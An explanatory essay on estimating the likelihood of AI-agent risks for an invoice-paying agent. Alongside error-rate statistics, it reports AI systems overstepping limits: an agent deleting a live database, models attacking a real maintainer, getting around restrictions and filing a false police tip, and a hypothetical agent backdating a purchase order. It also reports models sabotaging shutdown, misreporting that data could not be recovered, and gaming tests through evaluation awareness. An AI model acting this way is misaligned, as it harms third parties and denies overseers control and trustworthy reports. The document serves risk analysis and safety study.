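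Ord suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a human would need. Its success rate then declines exponentially, like the radioactivity of an isotope, and the 50% horizon (T50) is its half-life:

chance of success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t / T50)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%. Ord considered that ratio, about 0.25, close enough to the predicted 0.32 for such noisy data. He inferred that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

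Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after reading an analysis by Hamilton (2026). Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter, k:

chance of success on a task of length t = 0.5^((t / T50)^k)

The failure rate stays constant during the task if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans.

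The choice of curve makes a large difference for short, routine work. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, at about 12 hours. If each invoice were a ten-minute task of the kind METR uses, the agent would get about 10 of the month's 1,000 invoices wrong with a constant failure rate, and about 52 wrong with k at 0.6. METR fits a third curve, a logistic one, which Hamilton found to match the data about as well as the Weibull. According to Ord, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic curve's. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would need many more tasks, and very short ones. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the curves apart at failure rates around 0.01%.

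The fitted curves may not show what happens within a task. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 1% chance of failure per minute and the other half 10%. The average failure rate is 5.5% in the first minute but about 1.5% after 30 minutes, because most of the surviving attempts are then at the 1% tasks, even though no task's own rate has changed. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that, unless METR's curve is steep, a mixture of constant rates can reproduce it exactly, and so can rates that rise during each task.

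Zhao then measured how often repeated runs of the same task agreed, which helps separate differences between tasks from changes within them. The main analyses gave no evidence of a falling rate. In the older of METR's two data sets, comparisons between runs from separate batches pointed to a rising rate for all five of the strongest models, and in the newer one for three of the five that Zhao could test. But these conclusions hold only if the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one, and Zhao showed that they can be harder. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through 100 arithmetic chains, eight times each at 24 steps and eight times each at 48. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when another 24 steps followed. In a later experiment on the same model, most of the difference came from the longer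 lists of numbers in the prompt.

So METR's data neither establish a constant failure rate nor rule it out, and they provide even less evidence about the newest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon and attributes the wide range to how few of METR's tasks were hard enough to test the model. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hamilton and Zhao both used METR's earlier tasks.

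Even if the shape of these curves were settled, a risk manager could not safely take a likelihood from them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a minute of human work is not a uniform unit either. Real work may also be harder than benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

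### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A mistake that stays in an agent's working record can make later ones more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied this with a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, without reasoning before it answered. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns.

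The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong. The more errors this history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 also did worse after a history with errors. They were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, so the length of the conversation was not the cause. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and that a text full of mistakes is most likely to continue with more mistakes.

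Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that do not reason. When Zhao gave a model the second half of an arithmetic chain as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell back to that of a short task. These experiments used simple sums rather than office work, but they suggest that the manufacturer could take the easy precaution of starting each invoice in a fresh session with verified data.

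A fresh session does not fix data that are already wrong. Sinha and colleagues counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to its existing total, even if that total was wrong. A model that adds 7 to a wrong total makes no new mistake, but the result is still wrong. Similarly, an agent that never self-conditions can process an invoice without error from a supplier record that it corrupted in March. This is a compounding error, a small mistake at one step that later steps build on. The n-step formula does not capture it, because it includes only the number of chances the agent has to make a first mistake.

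Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn and be right at least 80% of the time. The figure was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At a constant error rate, that is about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5, one in 1,900 for Claude and one in 540 for Gemini. The rate in the manufacturer's example is roughly what a leading model achieved at addition in 2025. Newer models are probably better at addition, but processing invoices is harder.

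### Losses that grow until someone notices

The $1,500 that each error costs the manufacturer is not a fixed amount like the price of a stolen laptop. Suppose that a wrong price in a supplier's record makes the company overpay by $500 a month. An error that someone finds after a week costs a little over $100, and one that lasts a year costs $6,000. The average is $1,500 only if staff take three months on average to find an error. The yearly exposure therefore has three factors:

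errors per year × loss per month × months until detection = 24 × $500 × 3 = $36,000

Halving the time to detection saves as much as halving the error rate, and is often easier, since the manufacturer can check its records more often but cannot retrain the model. With two new errors a month and three months to find each, about six records are wrong at any moment.

The NIST template has no field for time to detection. A careful manager could allow for it in the impact cell, but a reader would see only $1,500 and could not tell that the figure depends on how often somebody checks. Other methods do include detection, such as failure mode and effects analysis, where one of the three ranks is for how hard a fault is to detect.

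With these details, the manufacturer's entry for the agent's own mistakes might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | The accounts-payable agent saves a wrong price in a supplier's record, and the company overpays later invoices. |
| Likelihood | 24 errors a year (1 per 10,000 steps, at 240,000 steps a year) |
| Time to detection | 3 months on average |
| Impact | $500 a month until corrected, or $1,500 per error |
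| Exposure | $36,000 a year |
| Response | Each month, a clerk compares changed records with the signed contracts; $10,000 a year |
| Residual exposure | $6,000 a year |

The residual figure assumes that the monthly check catches every error, so each one lasts half a month on average. The check costs $10,000 and removes $30,000 of exposure. The entry is also easier to keep up to date. If the company doubles the number of invoices it gives the agent and the error rate stays the same, the manager can double the likelihood without retesting the agent.

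Missing units are therefore a weak argument against registers. Quinn and colleagues already ask for a consistent time frame. A company can provide one, and also record volume and detection time, by adding one column and a few words to the existing columns. The repaired entry can be ranked against a fire or a strike, and it suggests a sensible control. It still needs an error rate from the company's own invoices, because no benchmark can supply one.

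### Errors that nobody finds

The error rate and the detection time are both based on errors that somebody found. Some errors are easy to find, such as when an underpaid supplier calls, but an overpaid supplier may say nothing. The consultancy Kroll, which sells assessments of agent risk, warns that errors can build up unnoticed, especially where one agent's output feeds another, until they show up as a financial loss, a customer complaint or a regulatory inquiry. It adds that agents often continue confidently where older software would have stopped with an error message.

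Suppose staff find 18 of the 24 errors each year, after three months on average, and never find the other six. The manager's records would show 18 errors at $1,500 each, for an annual exposure of $27,000. But each undetected error keeps costing $500 a month, and their number grows by six every year. After three years there are 18 undetected errors, which together cost $9,000 a month, four times the monthly average for the recorded errors.

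METR scores its tasks automatically and reviews suspicious runs. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had been scored as successful. A company that never reviews its agent's apparent successes would have counted those rejected runs as successes.

The manufacturer can look for silent errors by checking invoices at random, but this is slow if only one invoice in 500 has an error. A clerk who checks 50 invoices a month has about a 10% chance of finding an error in a given month and about a 70% chance over a year. The clerk also has to compare each invoice with the contract, because an invoice that the agent paid from a wrong supplier record will match that record. The manufacturer could also plant errors in a test copy of its records and count how many its checks catch. If they catch 15 of 20, the manager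 has a rough basis for raising the recorded error rate by a third, but only for the kinds of error that were planted.

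## Goal misgeneralization and likelihoods that testing cannot supply

Random checks and planted errors both produce an error rate by counting failures. But an agent can pay every test invoice correctly and still go wrong when its work changes, if it has learned a goal that happens to call for the same test payments as the intended one. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, where a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. A manager who has to enter a likelihood for this risk may have thousands of test results and no failures to count.

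### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021), which describes an agent trained to play a simple video game called CoinRun. The player's character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and tries to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, against a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places within the agent's reach, the agent still got past the enemies and ran to the end of the level, but it often missed the coin.

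The researchers had rewarded the right thing, but "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same reward on every training level, so the agent could not learn from the rewards which goal was intended. On the new levels, it still ran and jumped well but pursued the wrong goal it had learned in training.

The more often Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random during training, the less often the agent ran past it. Shah and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough to train an agent that went for the coin wherever it was. The remedy was simple, but the researchers could apply it only because they knew that the coin's position mattered.

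*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of the result. If a training environment fits two substantially different goals equally well, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one outside that environment. The proof shows that this can happen but not how often, so a risk manager cannot use it to estimate a likelihood.

### Invoices for returned goods

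Suppose the vendor of the manufacturer's accounts-payable agent trains it on the company's archive of past invoices, which leaves out disputed ones, and instructs it to pay only what the company owes. In the remaining cases, the company owed the money if the invoice matched an order and a delivery note, so "pay what the company owes" and "pay whatever matches" lead to the same payments. Later the company starts returning defective parts, and some suppliers bill for them anyway. The agent reads the return slip and files it correctly, but pays the invoice because it matches the order and delivery note.

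A wrong payment can have other causes, and they would look different in testing.

| Cause | Example at the manufacturer | Result of testing on archived invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | The agent misreads amounts | Some failures, from which the manager can estimate a rate |
| Badly specified objective | The vendor rewards the agent for every invoice it clears, owed or not | High scores on the vendor's measure, but wrong payments if a clerk checks the contracts |
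| Goal misgeneralization | The vendor rewards only correct payments, but every matching invoice in training was owed | No failures until someone adds invoices that match but are not owed |
| Deliberate deception | The agent recognizes the tests and behaves well so that the company will put it to work | No failures as long as it can recognize the tests |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example of a badly specified objective, a problem the CoinRun experiment did not have. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often.

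Telling a wrong goal from incompetence takes an extra measurement. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes one in a game where a mouse collects keys to open chests. The test levels had at most three chests within reach, so a mouse carrying more than three keys was collecting keys for their own sake. It scored poorly but was plainly good at finding keys. The manufacturer could similarly check whether the agent had read and filed the return slips for the invoices it wrongly paid.

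Deception requires the agent to recognize a test and plan around it, whereas a misgeneralized agent behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. More varied test invoices can therefore expose an agent that pays any invoice that matches, but a deceptive agent may pass those tests too.

### What 3,000 clean invoices establish

Suppose the manufacturer tests the agent on 3,000 archived invoices and it gets every one right. The manager should not conclude that the error rate is zero, because a rare error might not have come up. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. It starts from the same formula as for independent steps, (1 − p)^n, with p now the error rate per invoice and n the number of invoices. Setting the chance of a clean record at 5% gives:

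(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 3,000 invoices, the 95% upper bound is about 0.1% per invoice, or 12 wrong payments a year at the manufacturer's volume of 12,000. Passing the test is useful evidence against ordinary mistakes, because an agent that made an error in one invoice in 500, the rate in the earlier example, would have about 1 chance in 400 of passing.

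The bound holds only if the test invoices are like the live ones. Suppose 2% of live invoices are for goods the company has returned, the archive contains no such invoices, and the agent pays all the invoices for returned goods. It would make 240 wrong payments a year, 20 times the upper bound. A larger test on 30,000 archived invoices would lower the bound to 0.01%, but the agent would still make 240 wrong payments a year.

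Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows why. Suppose the manager starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the agent has learned to pay whatever matches. The odds are then 1 to 9, and the rule is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a clean test if the goal is wrong ÷ chance of a clean test if it is right)

Both goals lead to the same payments on archived invoices, so the test result is equally likely under either goal and the likelihood ratio is 1. The manager's estimate should therefore stay at 10%, however long the test was. A single invoice for returned goods would be stronger evidence than all 3,000 archived invoices, because only an agent that pays whatever matches would pay it.

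The manufacturer can add such invoices to its tests. If it tests 60 and the agent correctly refuses them all, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on the error rate for invoices of this kind, or 12 of the 240 a year. The company might also test cancelled orders, part deliveries and credit notes. Each addition rules out one wrong goal that somebody has thought of, but the manager still has no rate for the others, because no one can draw a random sample from invoices that nobody has imagined. Criminals also look for cases that the tests missed, so the bound does not apply to the fraudulent email in entry 14.

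### Evidence from language models

CoinRun agents learn one game from scratch, whereas the models inside office agents were trained on a vast amount of text and can follow written instructions. These models may therefore be much less likely to confuse a coin with a wall. Clear cases of goal misgeneralization in them are harder to find. An early one, which *Institutional AI* (2026) summarizes, involved Gopher, a language model from DeepMind. Researchers had it evaluate arithmetic expressions and ask for the values of any unknown variables. When an expression had no unknowns, Gopher asked a needless question.

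A survey of agent failures, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), describes how a more harmful failure could arise. People who rate a model's work during training may reward work that looks correct instead of work that completes the task. Over a long task, even a small difference between the agent's goal and the intended one can affect many actions before anyone detects it. This claim is based on argument, not observation. The survey also covers process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning. They can catch errors in mathematics, but nobody has yet shown that they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective through a long series of sound steps.

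The most detailed recent evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model tried to get malicious code into a real software project run by somebody unconnected with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports at least one action outside the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) announced a study that replayed the worst run to find out why it happened.

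Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, started from the model's own summary of its work, taken just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person and the internet connection was real. Then they either let the model continue the task, with simulated tools to prevent harm, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test. When asked directly, with about four statements added, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it carried on with the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

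Five other models also often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm a real person. The gap between the models' answers and actions depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Many of Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were bad. In 90% of its answers, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 types of invalid reason, all of which favored the conclusion that would let the model continue.

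This may or may not be goal misgeneralization. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training to avoid harm may carry over to direct questions better than to long, difficult tasks, which would fit the definition. They also suggest that training may have favored models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish a task, which sounds more like a badly specified objective. They lacked the details of Anthropic's training needed to decide between these explanations. The gap matters to a risk manager whatever its cause, because asking an agent about company policy is an easy and tempting test that can miss it. The manufacturer's agent might correctly answer that the company does not owe money for returned goods, and then pay for them.

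### Clean records with different causes

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 invented hacking challenges, all simulated, and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried.

There were 300 runs for Opus 5.5, so the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1%. That bound is too low, since the runs were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios, and attempts at the same scenario may tend to end the same way. If they always did, there would in effect be only 100 results and the bound would be 3%. A more serious problem is that the recent Anthropic models often reasoned that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend). Mythos 5 had done so in only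 2% of runs. The researchers therefore could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or better at recognizing the test.

GPT-5.5 also had zero failures in 500 runs, but for a different reason. When it did not go through with an attack, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, which might include being unable to open an email account. It might attack more often where attacking is easier. Both results would appear in a register as zero failures.

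Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have been more careful if it had believed them. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model says that it is in a simulation. A model can be wrong about this, as Mythos 5 was when it said that a real person was simulated.

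The problem persists in newer models. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic found signs that test awareness influenced a choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit of Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior. Without such an estimate, readers cannot correct the test results for the effect.

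A clean record in one kind of test may also mean little for another. In April, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) reported in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that they found no confirmed sabotage of research in any of four models. The incident at the same institute came three months later and involved a different model doing a different task. Although the earlier result was not wrong, nobody could have used it to estimate the chance of the incident.

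### Agreeing with a rating and doubting the evidence

The companies that build these models have far more evidence about them than the manufacturer will, but they also struggle to estimate likelihoods from it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of July 2026, expresses its confidence in its main claims in words. For example, it calls severe, undetected misalignment across all of a model's behavior "very unlikely", and it lists undetected test awareness among its limitations.

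Three METR researchers reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but the reviewers say they did not change any conclusions during the company's checks.

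A reader can accept the rating and still doubt the methods. A method that would give the answer "low" whether the risk was low or moderate provides no evidence for either, just as the clean invoices provided no evidence about the agent's goal. The reviewers had separate grounds to think the risk was low, but those grounds weaken as models become more capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similarly divided verdict on another part. It agreed that the risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

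*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes this complaint more generally. There are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and when a company reports good results on an alignment benchmark, outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the model to do well on it. The manufacturer's worry about invoices is much more modest and easier to test, but if it buys an agent built on one of these models, it also takes on any risks the developer could not measure.

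### Can a likelihood always be stated?

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used the word risk for chances that can be measured. A champagne maker, for example, cannot know which bottles will burst, but knows from experience roughly what share will, and can treat the breakage as a cost of production. Business decisions are often one of a kind, with no similar cases to count, and Knight called these uncertainty. Duplicate payments at the manufacturer are a risk in Knight's sense because about 100 occur each year, while the chance that the agent has learned the wrong goal is an uncertainty.

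Bayesians reply that a person always has some degree of belief, and that choices reveal it. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring belief through bets in the 1920s, and the statistician Leonard Savage later built a full theory of decisions on similar ideas. For example, a company could offer the manager a choice between $1,000 if the agent turns out to have the wrong goal and $1,000 if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. If the manager finds the two offers equally attractive when ten balls are red, the manager's probability that the agent has the wrong goal is 10%. A company that lets the agent release payments is acting as if this probability were small enough, even if it refuses to state a number.

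The Bayesian reply shows that the likelihood cell can be filled. It does not make the number a measurement, and a single figure does not show how firmly the manager holds it. Suppose one estimate of 10% comes from 100 failures in 1,000 similar cases, and another is a hunch that the manager gives the same weight as one failure in ten cases. If the next case is a failure, the first estimate rises to 101 in 1,001, still about 10%, while the second rises to 2 in 11, or about 18%. A Bayesian can record this difference by giving a distribution over possible probabilities, but the register's likelihood cell usually holds only one number.

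### Four ways to fill the cell

Suppose the manufacturer adds an entry for the chance that the agent has learned some goal other than paying what the company owes. Using returned goods as a guide, the manager assumes 240 wrong payments of $1,000 each in the first year, for an impact of $240,000.

| Likelihood cell | Exposure | Place among the agent's other entries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $24,000 | Below the fraudulent email ($30,000) and ordinary mistakes ($36,000) |
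| 1% to 30% | $2,400 to $72,000 | Anywhere from below both to above both |
| 10%, weak evidence | $24,000, weak evidence | Below both, with a warning |
| Not measurable | None | No place |

A subjective probability is attractive mainly because it lets the register work as usual. That is also its main danger, because a manager's guess of 10% looks the same as a 10% calculated from ten years of records, and an executive who sorts the register by exposure will treat the two alike. Surveying experts can replace one person's guess with many, but the experts may have no more failures to count than the manager does.

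**A range** shows that the ranking is uncertain, but can still support a decision. Suppose that a test with invoices for returned goods, cancelled orders and disputed bills costs $1,000 and removes half the exposure. Even at a likelihood of 1%, the test removes $1,200 of exposure, which is more than it costs, so everyone who accepts the range should agree to it. A clerk who checks every payment before it goes out, for $40,000 a year, is worth the money only if the likelihood is above about 17%. The range does not show whether it is, so the manager needs better evidence or a cheaper control. Choosing the ends of the range also takes judgment, and people often make the range too narrow.

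Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger in Norway, proposes **grading the strength of the evidence**. Assessors would judge the knowledge behind a probability separately from the probability itself. The knowledge is weak if the assumptions are great simplifications, if relevant data are missing or unreliable, if experts disagree, or if nobody understands the process well. The manufacturer's 10% rests on weak knowledge by at least two of these criteria, data and understanding. For Aven, weak knowledge can be a reason to give a risk more attention than its probability alone would justify. An organization still has to decide how much more, and the owner of an entry has a motive to call the evidence strong if weak evidence brings extra scrutiny.

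NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, supports the entry "not measurable". It tells organizations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure, and adds that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. A register can easily treat such a risk as low by accident. A spreadsheet may sort an entry without an exposure to the bottom, and a rule that drops entries below a minimum exposure may remove it.

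For this entry, a likelihood range with a grade for the evidence seems best. The range shows which controls are worth buying, and the grade shows that the ranking of risks may be unreliable. The company would also need a rule that keeps entries with weak evidence on the list even when their exposure is low. If the manager cannot defend any range narrower than 0 to 100%, "not measurable" is more honest, but the entry then needs an owner, a response and a review date, because its score will not bring it to anyone's attention.

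### Controls that do not depend on the number

In February 2026 the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, extended NIST's framework to agents in its *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication about digital advertising, the profile acknowledges that many techniques for measuring risk are underdeveloped, especially for deception and for behavior that emerges when capabilities combine. It recommends testing agents under difficult conditions, such as partial system failures, tight deadlines and sudden changes in their environment. This would make the manufacturer's tests more varied, as scattering the coins did for CoinRun's levels.

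The profile also recommends treating sufficiently capable agents as untrusted because they might subvert oversight, without assuming that they intend to. The organization then restricts and monitors an agent even though it cannot say how likely the agent is to misbehave. The register entry therefore depends less on the likelihood cell and more on the response cell, particularly on whether the controls would stop an agent with the wrong goal.

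Stanford Law School's commentary *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* praises the profile as the most comprehensive public framework for managing the risks of agents, but doubts its controls would work because they assume an agent acts in separate steps that a person can review. A checkpoint triggered by a certain number of calls to outside software may come after the decision that mattered. Shutting down one agent does not stop other agents it has already given work to. The commentary prefers controls that approve or block an action before it happens, and promotes its author's own catalog of 48 controls.

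The criticism is partly unfair. By PPC Land's account, the profile also calls for two safeguards that come before any harm: checking an agent's plans before it carries them out, and mandatory human review of high-risk actions. But the commentary is right that timing matters, because a review after every 50 payments would come after the manufacturer's money was gone. The commentary also mentions that the profile cites tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100. That rate applies to those models under those test conditions. A manager who copied it into a register would have no way of knowing how closely the manufacturer's own agent and invoices resemble them.

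The manufacturer could require a clerk to approve any payment for which the agent has filed a return slip. That would stop the losses on returned goods at little cost, but it depends on somebody having foreseen the problem with returned goods. Requiring a clerk's approval for every payment above $5,000 would catch some of the wrong payments that nobody had foreseen, but it would miss all the returned-goods invoices because they are only $1,000 each.

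## Unauthorized actions and scenarios nobody listed

A limit on payments above $5,000 concerns the agent's job, which is to pay invoices, but an agent can also act outside its job. Suppose a courier's invoice reaches the manufacturer without a purchase order number, and the accounts-payable agent cannot find a matching order. The agent's account has the same access as a clerk's, which includes the purchasing system. The agent creates an order for the right amount, backdates it by a day, matches the invoice to it and pays. The company owed the courier the money, but a purchase order is supposed to show that a buyer approved the expense, and no buyer had. The register has no entry for this because nobody at the company imagined it.

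### Ability, authority and intention

An agent's tools and permissions determine what it can do. Its authority covers only the actions that someone with the power to approve them has approved, and its user's intention may differ from both. These three are nearly the same in a payment script, because a programmer writes only the steps the company wants, but any two of them can differ with an agent.

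Creating the courier's purchase order was an unauthorized action. The agent was able to create it, but only a buyer had the authority to approve it, and no buyer had. According to NDTV, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had similarly sent emails in tests without human permission.

What an agent is authorized to do can differ from what people intend it to do. Company policy authorizes the agent to pay any invoice that matches an order and a delivery note, but nobody intended it to pay for parts that the company had sent back. An agent can also do exactly what its user wants and still act without authorization. For example, a clerk who tells the agent to pay a friend's firm early intends the payment but has no authority to approve it.

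A user may also want something that the agent cannot do as asked. If a clerk wants every invoice cleared by Friday and one has no purchase order, the agent should stop and report the problem rather than exceed its authority to finish the task. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic's models sometimes work around a restriction when they cannot complete a task as given, which the company calls "persistence".

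Ordinary access controls check only whether an account has permission to take an action. The purchasing system accepted the courier's order because the agent's account had permission to create one, so a manager who searched the log for refused requests would not find it.

### Asset, threat, vulnerability, consequence

*Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), another companion to NIST's main report on registers, breaks the description of a risk into four parts. The asset is any resource that helps the organization meet its objectives, including people, services and data. The threat is a source of harm and the event it could set off. The vulnerability is a weakness or other existing condition that makes the event possible. The consequence is what happens to the asset if the threat exploits the vulnerability.

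One of their examples is the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, in which a criminal group seeking money exploited a known software flaw and put organizations' data at risk. The threat (the criminals), the asset (the data) and the vulnerability (the flaw) were separate, so a company could protect its data by fixing the flaw, without having to catch the criminals.

In the case of the courier's invoice, the agent is an asset because the company relies on it to pay suppliers. It is also the source of the threat, because it creates the false order, and the vulnerability, because it has more access than it needs and can decide what to do when a search fails. Only the consequence, an expense that no buyer approved, is separate from the agent.

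The form still works here, because an employee can fill the same three parts. Quinn and colleagues count people among an organization's assets, list insiders as a source of threats, and give the example of an untrained employee who falls for a fraudulent email.

It does make the entry harder to write. The guide's sample threat analysis lists each human source's motivation as accidental or intentional and marks software defects "n/a". Motivation affects the likelihood and the choice of response. The agent did not create the order by accident, as someone might by pressing the wrong key, and it had nothing to gain from the order. But "n/a" would group the agent with database crashes, even though it chose the action to reach a goal.

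Choosing a control is also harder. Companies could fix the flaw that WannaCry exploited without losing anything they wanted, but removing an agent's discretion would reduce it to a script. The entry therefore has to specify which discretion or access is the problem. That is easy here because the agent does not need to create purchase orders, so the company can remove that permission. But someone has to think of the scenario first. Quinn and colleagues ask managers for "practical and imaginative scenarios" and warn that any risk they miss at this stage will also be missing from the later analysis.

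Three real cases give some idea of how much a careful manager could have imagined beforehand.

### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported on X that a coding agent from Replit had deleted the live database of an application he was building. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission. Afterward the agent told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and said that the company would separate its customers' test databases from their live ones.

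A manager could have written this entry beforehand: "The coding agent runs a destructive command on the live database, and the company loses customer records until staff restore them." Programmers have long deleted live databases by mistake, so the event was easy to imagine. The entry describes the right event and suggests the control that Replit later announced.

However, a manager would probably have misjudged the freeze by recording it as an existing control and lowering the estimated likelihood. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still delete the data. The entry would also have left out the agent's false statement about recovery. Its impact estimate assumes that staff will restore the records, but they might not try if they believe the agent.

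### A false murder tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

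In the best-known case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, 2026, it came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia that had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page gave no description of a culprit. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They found it in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

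According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying anything and making destructive submissions. The list did not include submitting forms. Like a risk manager, whoever wrote the instructions had to list in advance what might go wrong, and the five prohibitions were sensible.

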